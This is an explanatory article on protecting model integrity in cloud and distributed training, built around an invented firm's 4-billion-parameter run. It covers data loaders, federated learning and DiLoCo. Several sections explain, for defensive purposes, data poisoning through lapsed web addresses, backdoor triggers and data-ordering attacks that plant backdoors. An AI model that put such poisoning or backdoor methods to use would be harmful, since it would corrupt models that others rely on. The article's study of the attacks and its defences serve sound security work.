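# Training deep learning models in the cloud: how the work is divided and how to protect the model's integrity

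## The parts of a cloud training run

Deep learning is a way of building software around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters on examples until the network, also called a model, does its task well. A language model's task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. When training needs more than one machine, developers often rent computers by the hour from a company called a cloud provider and divide the work among them.

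A cloud training run can involve several companies. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 GPUs, the chips that do the training arithmetic. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the software that managed the machines, NVIDIA looked after the hardware, and VAST Data looked after the storage. An owner in Upstage's position needs some way of knowing that the model has integrity, meaning that the finished model is the one its own data, code and settings should have produced, with nothing altered by an outsider.

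The running example from here on is an invented firm that trains a 4-billion-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens, in 100,000 steps of one million tokens each. Part of the data is public web text, which the firm has only as a list of addresses. The rest is records that 20 partner sites hold. The firm rents 64 GPUs and runs the modelling server, which keeps the model's current parameters.

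A large lab would consider a run of this size a trial. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a very similar run, in which a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 100 billion tokens in 47,684 steps. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, trained models of the same size on 100 billion tokens only to test design choices. It trained the final model, described in *SmolLM3* (2025), on 11.2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage.

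### One training step

A step starts with a batch, which in the example is one million tokens, or about 250 stretches of text of 4,000 tokens each. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program records an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows in the text. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The average error over the batch is the loss.

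The program then works backwards through the network and calculates, for each of the 4 billion parameters, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This list of 4 billion slopes is the gradient. In its simplest form the last part of the step is one subtraction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number (0.0002 for SmolLM3), and the resulting change is called the update. Most large runs use a refinement such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale the change. Because of these averages, a false gradient still affects the updates a dozen steps later at the settings Hugging Face used.

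When several GPUs share a step, they usually use data parallelism, in which each GPU has a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own part of the batch. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, the machines then combine their gradients so that every copy stays identical. In the example, each GPU processes about 15,600 tokens per step and contributes one sixty-fourth of the average. A faulty or hostile GPU therefore has little influence on each step unless it sends much larger numbers than the others, but a machine that does the averaging can change the entire result.

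### Why the work is divided

The first reason is time. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to 2.4 × 10²¹ operations for the example. Hugging Face planned on 216 trillion useful operations per second from each H100, an NVIDIA GPU, or 30% of the chip's peak. At that rate the example needs about 3,100 GPU-hours. One GPU would take over four months, while 64 would finish in two days, at one step every 1.7 seconds. A less finely tuned run can be much slower. *SHARE* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model needed 656 hours on eight A100s, an older chip, to train on a total of 28 billion tokens. At that pace 64 A100s would need about 12 days for the example.

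A training run that lasts days is a poor reason to buy 64 GPUs. In November 2026, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median posted price at $1.60 per GPU-hour for the group of chips that includes the H100. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $5.97 per H100-hour for capacity that customers reserve and prepay at Amazon. At those prices, the two-day run costs roughly $5,000 to $18,000. The difference also matters for security, since a firm may be tempted to choose a cheap provider it knows little about. Prices also change quickly, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents.

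Memory is another constraint, because during training a GPU has to hold the parameters, the gradient, the optimizer's averages and the intermediate results of the calculation. Hugging Face estimated that its 3-billion-parameter model would need 74 GB at peak, on a GPU with 80 GB. A 4-billion-parameter model at the same settings would not fit, so the company would have to split some of this data across several GPUs.

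Data volume matters less at this scale. Hugging Face's 11 trillion tokens filled about 24 TB, and at the same ratio the example's 100 billion would take up a little over 200 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. The data stays separate because other people hold it. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) describes central collection as costly, privacy-sensitive or infeasible in many settings. A hospital among the 20 partners may have promised its patients that their records would stay on site. In the European Union, it would also need a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation before passing personal data to the firm.

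### The path of one record

Suppose one address on the firm's list leads to a recipe of about 1,000 tokens. The recipe passes through machines with different owners on its way into the model.

| Stop | What the record is there | Usual owner of the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External source | A web page, or a partner's record | The website's host, or the partner |
| Local node (partner records only) | A cleaned record, or an update computed from it | The partner |
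| Storage | A file among many | The cloud provider; the firm holds the account |
| Data loader | A row of tokens in a batch | The cloud provider; the firm chooses the software |
| Cloud worker | A contribution to a gradient | The cloud provider |
| Modelling server | A tiny part of a change to the parameters | The firm in the example; often the cloud provider |
| Checkpoint | Nothing separate | The cloud provider, or the firm if it keeps its own copy |

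When the firm downloads data from the web, it receives whatever the server returns that day. A partner can choose to send its records, or to compute on site and send only the results, as in federated learning and split learning.

Hugging Face's training run ended up with many copies of its dataset. The company's shared network drive ran short of space and began to evict parts of the dataset in the middle of training, so the team copied all 24 TB to the local disks of each of its 48 machines and to a spare. A replacement machine could fetch the data from Amazon's remote storage in three hours or from a neighbouring machine in half that time, which made the neighbour the obvious choice. A check on the original in remote storage would not cover data copied from another worker's disk.

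The data loader, the software that turns stored data into batches, also affects what the model trains on. Soon after its training run began, Hugging Face replaced its loader because the old one was slowing the run. The loss then became noisier because the new loader read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch, even though the stored text had not changed. The team fixed this by reshuffling the data on every machine. Someone who controlled the loader could deliberately cause the same problem, or skip and repeat records, without changing any stored file.

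The cloud worker turns the text of the recipe, together with about 14,600 other tokens, into a gradient of 4 billion numbers, which takes up about 8 GB if each number takes two bytes. This does not guarantee that the recipe stays secret, since Dang and colleagues list gradient leakage, the recovery of private data from gradients, among the known risks. It also makes integrity much harder to check, because nobody can read the gradient the way they could read the recipe.

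What happens next depends on which machines combine the gradients. A modelling server concentrates trust in one place, as Dang and colleagues point out, and it can become a bottleneck. In clusters whose machines trust one another, developers commonly use AllReduce, in which the GPUs exchange and average gradients among themselves without a lasting server. The run that Lablup describes worked this way. The parameters then change only on the training machines, and if those are rented, the model's owner controls none of the hardware that changes them. The invented firm updates the parameters on its own server, which adds network traffic. Hugging Face measured 42 GB per second between machines in its cluster, enough to move 8 GB in a fifth of a second. An office line that carried 1 GB per second would need eight seconds, but a training step should last only 1.7 seconds. The firm must put its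 server close to the rented GPUs or exchange updates less often.

The last part is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the training state at one moment. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), that state includes the optimizer's averages and smaller items such as the seeds of the random number generators. Each checkpoint in the run Lablup describes was about 1,295 GB, or nearly 13 bytes per parameter, which suggests a checkpoint of about 50 GB for the example. Hugging Face saves one every two hours, uploads it to remote storage and deletes the local copy once it has confirmed the backup.

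A training run saves checkpoints and, after a stop, resumes from the last one. Lablup counted one abnormal stop for every 56 hours of training. Anyone who can write to the checkpoint storage between the save and the restart can replace the whole model without access to the data or the GPUs. The firm also cannot open a checkpoint to see what data went into it. No entry in the file corresponds to the recipe, for example, because its effect is spread across the parameters and mixed with the effects of every other record.

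### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security specialists separate three kinds of harm, and a training run can suffer any one of them without the others.

Availability means timely access to a system and its results. On the final day of training StarCoder, an earlier Hugging Face model, the team found that a leftover delete command in a script had erased the entire checkpoint folder. A copy from the day before survived, so the team had to repeat one day of training. Confidentiality means protecting information from people who have no right to it. If an employee of the cloud provider copied the invented firm's checkpoint and sold it, the firm would lose a secret, but its own model would be unchanged.

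Integrity fails when someone changes what goes into the model or how the machines train it. Suppose a web address on the firm's list lapses, and a stranger buys it and posts different text there. The download succeeds, the run finishes on time and nothing leaks, but the model has learned from material the firm never chose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes this way of tampering with web-scale training data and calls such attacks "increasingly practical".

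Loss of integrity is also the hardest of the three to notice, as an accident at Hugging Face illustrates. SmolLM3's parameters were split between pairs of GPUs, and a bug gave both halves the same random seed. The loss fell as it should and the test scores rose. The team noticed a problem only after a trillion tokens, when it compared the model with saved checkpoints of an older one little more than half its size and found that the new model was doing worse. It fixed the bug and started again. No outsider was involved, so this was not a breach of integrity in the sense used here. But the team had used the same split in trial runs on 100 billion tokens, as long as the invented firm's entire run, and the results had made sense. An attacker who wanted to hide a fault would presumably make it harder to notice than this accidental one.

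*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation by its outcome: an attacker forces a system to perform badly at its intended purpose and in line with the attacker's aims. Model integrity is a stricter standard, because a model that someone has altered fails it even if no one has yet seen the model behave badly. This suits an owner who must decide whether to accept a model before anyone has used it much.

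### Poisoning, backdoors and hashes

Poisoning is interference with a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some training examples, as in the case of the lapsed web address. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters, directly or by sending false updates, as when a dishonest partner site returns made-up gradients.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The standard example in Vassilev and colleagues is a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier give the attacker's label. A language model with a backdoor might write sound code for everyone except users who mention a certain product. Ordinary tests will miss this because the people who write them don't know the trigger. Poisoned data or a change to the training code can plant a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues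 single out code changes as a danger when a developer hands training to a more powerful party, and renting GPUs can come close to that arrangement.

The basic tool for detecting silent changes to a file is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If the firm records each data file's hash when it approves the file, any machine can later recompute the hash and check that it matches. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes writing the hashes of training datasets, before training starts, to a log that allows additions but no changes.

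A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was taken. If the text was already poisoned, the hash will still match. Legitimate processing also breaks the match. After Hugging Face reshuffled its data on each machine, for example, hashes of the earlier files would no longer have matched. A firm that relies on hashes has to take a new one after every step that rewrites the data, and has to know that the step did what it was supposed to do.

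## Where to prepare the training data

Before a GPU can train on a web page or a hospital record, a program has to turn it into rows of numbers. The invented firm can do this in three ways: prepare all the data in advance and store the result, prepare it during training on the ordinary processors (CPUs) of the rented training machines, or rent separate machines that prepare batches and send them over the network. Engineers usually choose based on speed and cost, but the choice also determines how many machines can change the data and how easily anyone can find out later what the model trained on.

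### From a stored record to a batch

First, decoding opens the file, decompresses it and recovers the text or, for a picture, a grid of colour values. Filtering drops records that fail a quality check. Tokenizing replaces the text with numbers that stand for tokens, and cuts long documents into pieces. Packing puts short documents together in one row. A row in the firm's batch holds 4,000 tokens, so the recipe from the previous section, which has about 1,000, goes in a row with others. Mixing keeps the sources in the proportions the firm has chosen, such as nine rows of web text to one row of partner records. Batching then collects about 250 rows for one training step. Loaders usually also shuffle the data at one or more of these points.

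An auditor can check decoding or tokenizing one record at a time, but packing is harder to check because the contents of a row depend on the records that came before it. *ZEPHON* (Böther, Wills et al., 2026) gives an example with two open rows that each hold ten units and a stream of three-unit documents. If one packer starts with both rows empty and another starts with one row half full, they never start producing the same rows, however long the stream. Removing a single record early in a run can therefore change every later row. A harmless change, such as running the loader with more worker processes, can do the same, so an auditor who finds a mismatch may be unable to tell which one caused it.

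### In advance, or on the training machines

Preparing data in advance helps protect its integrity because the firm can read, sample and hash the finished files before it rents any GPUs. But every new filter means doing the work again, which Böther and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for collections of petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Decoded media also take up far more space than the compressed originals. *MegaScale-Data* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a data-loading system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reports growth of up to 200 times for data used to teach models to read text in images. Tokenized text stays small, and the firm's would still fit on one ordinary disk.

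If the training machines' CPUs prepare the data during the run, the firm needs no extra machines or storage, but the GPUs may have to wait for data. The likelihood of this depends on the kind of data. At ByteDance, audio took four times as much computation per token as images did, and 300 times as much as text. In a test by Böther and colleagues, one 96-core machine loaded and batched 59,000 rows of already tokenized text a second, about 400 times the roughly 150 rows a second that the firm's GPUs need.

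### Separate machines for preparation

Companies with more demanding data found years ago that a training machine's CPUs may not prepare data fast enough to keep its GPUs busy. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at Meta in which a machine with eight GPUs trained a recommendation model and also prepared its own data. The GPUs spent 56% of their time waiting for data, while the CPUs ran at 92% of capacity.

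Meta moved the work to a separate preprocessing service, in which a master divides the dataset into blocks of consecutive rows and assigns them to workers. The workers read, decrypt and decompress the blocks, transform the values and assemble batches. A client program on each training machine collects the finished batches. The master also restarts failed workers and adds new ones when ready batches run low. This design is sensible for speed, but it puts decrypted data on every worker. The workers also get their transformation code from the master, so an intruder who took over the master could probably change the data on all of them at once.

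Google's tf.data service, open source since 2020, similarly divides the work between a dispatcher, workers and clients. Audibert, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *tf.data service* that remote workers made training 31.7 times faster and 26.2 times cheaper on average. Those averages cover only jobs whose GPUs had been waiting for data; a job whose GPUs were already busy would gain little. Most training software presents each record exactly once per pass through the data, or epoch, but tf.data service can guarantee only that no record appears more than once. According to Audibert and colleagues, the occasional missing record made almost no difference to accuracy on Google's very large datasets. However, it makes auditing harder, because a record that an attacker withheld looks the same as one that the service lost in a crash.

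MegaScale-Data addresses a newer problem, the number of data sources. In a conventional loader, every worker process opens every source and keeps a connection, a description of the file and a buffer for each. In ByteDance's production trials, these took up more than 70% of the memory used for data preparation. MegaScale-Data splits the work between source loaders and data constructors. Each source loader handles particular sources and processes single records, for example by decoding an image. Data constructors assemble the results into batches and divide them to suit the GPUs. On clusters of up to 4,096 GPUs, Zhao and colleagues at ByteDance measured up to 4.5 times the training throughput of conventional loaders, with up to 13.5 times less CPU memory.

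Part of the gain comes from planning centrally which records go together. The computation needed for attention, the part of a model that compares tokens with one another, grows with the square of a text's length. A row that holds texts of 30 and 70 tokens takes 30² + 70² = 5,800 units of computation, 16% more than the 5,000 for a row with two texts of 50. MegaScale-Data rearranges records to even out such differences. An attacker could therefore hide tampering well in the planner, because changing the order of the data is its normal job.

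Separating roles can also help security. A source loader needs access only to its own sources, so the firm could give it credentials for those alone. *OffloadFS* (Moon, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit when it moves preparation onto the storage machine, which may touch only the disk blocks that the requesting machine has authorised. Image preparation ran up to 1.85 times faster with OffloadFS than with OCFS2, a file system that several machines can share.

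None of these systems has displaced the simple arrangement of running data loaders on the training machine. In October 2026, Böther and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company DatologyAI, still described this as the standard setup among the company's customers.

### What 20 workers add to the attack surface

Suppose the firm trained on images instead of text, and its 64 GPUs consumed 8,000 images a second. If one CPU worker can prepare 400 images a second, the run needs 8,000 ÷ 400 = 20 workers. With exactly 20, one failure would cut the supply to 7,600 images a second and leave the GPUs idle 5% of the time, so a careful planner would rent a few more.

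The ratio can be much worse. Zhao and colleagues at Meta needed between about 9 and 55 preprocessing servers for each eight-GPU machine, depending on the model. At those rates, 64 GPUs would need between 76 and 442 servers.

The table shows what the 20 workers add, assuming each worker is a separate machine with its own credential, each GPU machine has eight GPUs, and one more machine acts as dispatcher.

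| | Loaders on the training machines | 20 remote workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that handle readable training data | 8 | 28 |
| Machines that hand out preparation work | 0 | 1 |
| Credentials for reading stored data | 8 | 20 |
| Possible connections that carry batches between machines | 0 | 160 |

If all 20 workers shared one credential, a thief who broke into any one of them could read everything, and the firm could not cut off that worker without stopping the rest. Read-only credentials prevent workers from changing the stored files, but a worker can still read the files correctly and then alter the batches. In this example, one hostile worker would supply one image in 20.

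The firm has no reason to take this on for its actual run, which uses text. It can tokenize and pack the data once on a machine it controls, hash the finished files, and let the training machines load them.

### How the order of clean data can harm a model

Someone who controls the loader can choose the order of the records, even if every record is genuine and every file matches its hash. The order matters because each update changes the parameters, and the next gradient is computed at the new values.

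The order of training examples can change the result even in a model with a single parameter, w. Suppose w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Example A has the gradient w − 1, which pulls w towards 1, and example B has the gradient w + 1, which pulls it towards −1. Training on A and then B leaves w at −0.01, while B and then A leaves it at +0.01. This difference is tiny, but it can build up. If the loader alternates 100 copies of each, w never moves more than 0.1 from zero. If it sends all the As and then all the Bs, w ends up almost exactly at −1, so training on A has almost no effect on the final model.

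For two batches in a real network, the result is approximately:

parameters after A then B ≈ start − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

Here η is the learning rate, g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting point, and H_B (the Hessian) describes how B's gradient changes as the parameters move. The middle term is the same in either order, but the last term becomes η² H_A g_B if B comes first. An attacker can exploit this difference.

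Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues turned the effect into a practical attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). The attack could run in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, the sampling software or the part of the loader that fetches data ahead of time. The attacker needs no access to the victim's model. They let the first epoch run normally, copy the data and train a small model of their own on it. From then on, they rank the data by the small model's errors and feed it to the victim's model in a chosen order, such as lowest error first.

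The experiments used two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a set of news articles, AG News. The attacker changed only the order of whole batches in one version, and also chose which examples went into each batch in the other. The table gives test accuracy, with the range over four ways of ordering.

| Dataset | Normal training | Batches in a chosen order | Examples in a chosen order |
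| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The last column understates the damage to the image models because it gives the best accuracy at any time in training, which for them came in the first epoch, before the attack began. After that, they did little better than guess. Even when Shumailov and colleagues reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, accuracy was still 3% lower at the hundredth.

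They also planted a backdoor without adding any altered pictures to the training data. They calculated the gradient that pictures with a trigger would have produced, then searched random batches of genuine pictures for a batch with a similar gradient. In the best version, the model gave the attacker's label for 91% of test pictures with the trigger when the attacker had access to the model, and 68% without access. Ordinary poisoning with altered pictures reached 99%, and chance was about 10%. The result depended heavily on the trigger: the 91% and 68% came from a flag-like pattern, while a trigger made of nine white lines worked only 34% of the time even with access to the model. This attack also repeats some records and leaves out others, so a log of which records went into each batch could reveal the attack.

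It's unclear how much of this applies to the firm's run. Reordering whole batches of text did no measurable harm in these tests. The attacker also needed a full epoch to collect the data, and the firm plans to go through its data only once. But an intruder in the storage system could copy the files before training starts, so a single pass gives only partial protection.

Later experiments found effects of very different sizes. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small network on arithmetic with remainders. The network reached 99.5% accuracy when the examples came in a fixed order, but only 0.30% when the same examples were shuffled in the ordinary way, and a deliberately bad order stopped it from learning at all. This is an extreme result on an artificial task, over hundreds of epochs. LeDoux also points out that an audit of the training examples would miss the cause, since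 every example is legitimate. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They placed 100 chosen pictures of handwritten digits ahead of the other 59,900, and accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.93% to 95.04%. They ran each condition only once, so some of that difference may be chance.

The evidence closest to the firm's case concerns accidental changes in the order of the data. Böther and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 20 billion tokens with 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. With a standard loader, the order changed with the number of GPUs, and scores on one group of tests differed by up to 0.92 points. Deliberate reordering by an attacker would presumably do more harm, but none of these experiments tested it on a language model of the firm's size. Order can also matter if some of the data is already poisoned. In fine-tuning tests,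 *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that poison worked best when spread evenly through the run.

### Taking the choice of order away

Forming new batches in every epoch is an easy precaution, but it protects against only one kind of attack. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it reduced the drop in accuracy caused by reordering whole batches from about 12 points to about one or less. When the attacker could choose individual examples, accuracy never rose above about 35%, even with new batches in every epoch.

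A stronger approach is to prevent anyone from choosing the order of the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* ends by calling on developers to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a way to do this. The trainer derives a seed, a starting number, from the dataset and a random value, and a public random number generator turns the seed into the order. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the order. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number together with a proof that the trainer did not pick it. It also points out that if the dataset contains near-duplicates, someone can swap one record for its closest neighbour and get almost the same gradient, however random the selection was.

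The auditor also needs a record of the batches, because an update doesn't reliably show which data produced it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) extended the ordering attack to show that batches from a different dataset can be used to approximate a given update.

### Elastic determinism

A seed is of little use to an auditor if the loader produces different batches whenever the number of machines changes. This number changes often, for example when a run loses some of its GPUs and restarts on the rest. Zephon, the loader that Böther and colleagues built, has elastic determinism, which means that, within certain limits, it delivers the same batches in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs.

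Zephon divides the data into a fixed number of streams, called lanes. Each lane always produces the same rows in the same order, and each batch takes an equal share from every lane. With four lanes, two GPUs handle two lanes each and four GPUs handle one each, but the batch has the same contents in both cases. The number of lanes has to be a multiple of the number of GPUs that share the batch. To keep the order fixed within a lane, a single thread handles all the decisions that depend on earlier records, such as packing. Parallel workers do the rest, and Zephon puts their results back in order. In tests on 8 to 64 GPUs, Böther and colleagues confirmed with SHA hashes that the batches were identical. In the language-model experiment, the spread of 0.92 points shrank to 0.06. The guarantees, which include restarting correctly from a checkpoint, reduced loading speed by 16% for text and 22%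 for data that combined text and images.

An auditor could use this property without renting any GPUs. Suppose the firm logs a SHA-256 hash of each of its 100,000 batches, which takes up 3.2 MB. The auditor runs the same version of the loader on the same files with the same settings and compares the hashes. At the speed in the text test, loading all the rows would take about seven minutes, plus hashing time. The first mismatch would show the step at which the run departed from the plan. If the firm has packed its data in advance, it doesn't need Zephon, because an older loader, Mosaic Streaming, has the same property for data that a program can look up by position.

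However, Böther and colleagues built Zephon for reproducibility and debugging, and a hostile operator can get around it. A tampered loader could log the hash of the correct batch and pass a different one to the GPU. Computing the hash inside the training program, just before the batch is used, makes this harder but doesn't stop someone who controls the whole machine. Catching that person requires a replay audit, in which the auditor recomputes some of the training steps. Matching hashes also don't show whether the source data was poisoned before loading, and an attacker who picked the seed or the settings would get a harmful data order that reproduces perfectly. The firm should therefore fix the files and settings first, then draw the seed itself, and keep all three where the cloud provider cannot change them.

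The guarantee also applies only to the batches, not to the trained parameters. Runs with different numbers of GPUs add up gradients in different orders, and computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so two untampered runs on identical batches can still end with slightly different parameters. The guarantee is also limited to loaders on the training machines. Böther and colleagues leave remote workers to future work, so a firm that needs 20 of them can't yet rely on Zephon for this check.

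## Where to compute the model's updates

Once a batch is ready, a machine runs the model on it and calculates an update. The hypothetical firm could do all of this work on one rented cluster, leave part of it to the partners who hold the records, or spread it over several data centres. The choice determines what crosses the network, who could read the records and who could alter the model.

### Copying everything to one cluster

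In the simplest arrangement, the 20 partners upload their records to the firm's cloud storage, and the 64 GPUs train on them together with the web text. After that, the heavy traffic stays inside the cluster. Course slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) rank ways of dividing the work by how much trouble they cause. Data parallelism causes almost none because the model needs no changes. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs some of the model's layers and needs careful scheduling. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, so the GPUs must exchange results within every layer, and the slides recommend keeping it inside one machine.

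The upload itself is quick. A line that carries 1 gigabit (0.125 GB) a second would move the firm's entire 200 GB in 27 minutes. If a tenth of the tokens come from the partners, each partner holds about 1 GB, which takes eight seconds to send. All the arrangements below move more data than this upload.

The drawback is that the cloud provider's machines then hold the readable records, the code and the parameters, so the hospital that promised to keep its records on site can't take part.

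### Federated learning

In federated learning, the records stay where they are and the model travels. NVIDIA's *Federated learning background and architecture*, part of the manual for an older medical-imaging toolkit, describes one round roughly as follows:

1. A site proves its identity with a certificate and receives a token for later messages.
2. It downloads the current model from the server.
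3. It trains the model on its own records, for as many passes as it chooses.
4. It sends back the changed model, or only part of it.
5. When all the participating sites have answered, the server combines the results and starts the next round.

The usual way to combine them is federated averaging:

new model = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (n_K/n) w_K

Here w₁ to w_K are the models that the K sites return, n₁ to n_K are the numbers of records they trained on, and n is the total number of records. Suppose one site has 900 records and returns 0.50 for some parameter, while another has 100 records and returns 1.00. The new value is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.55. A plain average, which NVIDIA's server could also use, would give 0.75. The server usually has to trust the number of records each site reports, so a site can gain influence by exaggerating it.

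*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that federated averaging is the same as ordinary data parallelism if every site takes exactly one step, with the same batch size, before reporting to the server. Taking more local steps reduces traffic, but each copy of the model drifts further towards fitting its own site's records before the server averages the copies.

Each partner would also need at least two 80 GB GPUs, because the model is too large to train on one, but many hospitals have none. One pass through a partner's half a billion tokens of records would take only about 15 hours of H100 time.

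### What an update costs to send

Sending one of the firm's 8 GB updates over a 1 gigabit-per-second line takes 64 seconds. If a site sent an update after each of the 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take about 74 days, for a run that should last two days. If it sent one every 500 steps, the 200 transfers would take about 3.6 hours.

Those figures are for one sender and one direction. If all 20 partners' updates arrive over a single gigabit line at the firm's server, each round takes 21 minutes and the 200 rounds take about three days. Sending the new model back out over the same line adds the same amount of time.

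Federated learning would not save the firm bandwidth, because a single update is eight times the size of a partner's whole dataset. The firm's reason for choosing it has to be that the records are not allowed to leave the partners. For a hospital with 10 TB of scans, federated learning would save bandwidth, because uploading the scans would take 22 hours, much longer than uploading 200 updates.

### Training across distant sites

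The same idea is useful to a firm that owns all its data but can't rent enough GPUs in one place. Suppose it finds 16 GPUs at each of four data centres. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for H steps before they synchronize. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, write the exchange this way:

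Δ = average over the sites of (old parameters − the site's parameters after H steps)

new parameters = OuterOpt(old parameters, Δ)

Each site uses an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW for its local steps. The outer optimizer, OuterOpt, then applies the combined difference Δ as if it were a gradient. If OuterOpt only subtracted Δ, it would average the sites' models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of earlier changes forward and greatly improves the model.

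The firm takes about 14 minutes to run 500 steps. If the GPUs then had to wait for an exchange that takes 64 seconds in each direction, they would be idle 13% of the time. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids most of the wait by splitting the model into fragments and sending them at different times while training continues. It also shrinks each value it sends to 4 bits.

Streaming DiLoCo still needs all the sites to stay synchronized, so one broken machine can delay the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each site sends fragments to a central synchronizer and keeps training. The synchronizer combines the fragments it has received once a minimum number of sites have sent theirs, and it can wait a little longer for slower sites if the network has time to spare.

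That short wait improved the model's scores when Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips running at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight groups, the model averaged 54.4% on text tests and 37.6% on image tests. When it went ahead as soon as any one group was ready, the scores fell to 51.4% and 25.7%. Adding the short wait raised them to 55.3% and 37.0% without leaving any group idle.

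*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after failures. Model quality hardly differed. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under these failures averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with the decoupled method and 69.7% with the conventional one. In a real run across four US regions, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, a 12-billion-parameter model finished training more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization.

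*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers and small companies trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants took part, and nobody had vetted them in advance. Each participant took 30 local steps and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It kept most of what it didn't send and added it to the next update. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but it did worse on several other tests. LLaMA-2-70B is an old model and was trained on different data, so the comparison shows only that the method can produce a respectable model.

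Lidin and colleagues report compression of more than 146 times relative to 32-bit numbers, or 73 times relative to the firm's 16-bit numbers. The table applies this compression to the firm's model, again for one sender on a gigabit line in one direction.

| Form of the update | Size | Sent every step | Every 30 steps | Every 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits per value | 8 GB | 74 days | 59 hours | 3.6 hours |
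| 4 bits per value | 2 GB | 19 days | 15 hours | 53 minutes |
| 64 largest of every 4,096 values | 0.11 GB | 24 hours | 49 minutes | 3 minutes |

The right-hand column may be too optimistic. Covenant-72B synchronized every 30 steps and Decoupled DiLoCo every 24. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, synchronized every 100 steps, and Lidin and colleagues consider even that infrequent enough to harm the model. The firm would do better to compress its updates and exchange them more often than to rely on synchronizing every 500 steps.

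Anyone planning a run should be careful with published timings and measure the connection they will have. A Covenant-72B round had 20 minutes of computing and only 70 seconds of communication, with a stated download limit of 500 megabits a second for each node. But at that speed, downloading 20 compressed updates for a model that size, about 39 GB in total, would take over ten minutes. The limit may apply to each GPU rather than each participant.

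Distance alone is a smaller obstacle when the connections are good enough. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site, by overlapping traffic between the sites with traffic inside them.

### How much damage an update can take

Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over long fibre links to find out how imprecise the updates can be. On a small task with a 22,000-parameter network, 5 bits per value raised the final error by about 0.4% and 4 bits by 1.8%. Missing 2% of the exchanges raised it by roughly 0.8%, which was within the noise. A 70-million-parameter language model did well with even 1 bit per value, but only early in training, so these results don't establish safe settings for the firm.

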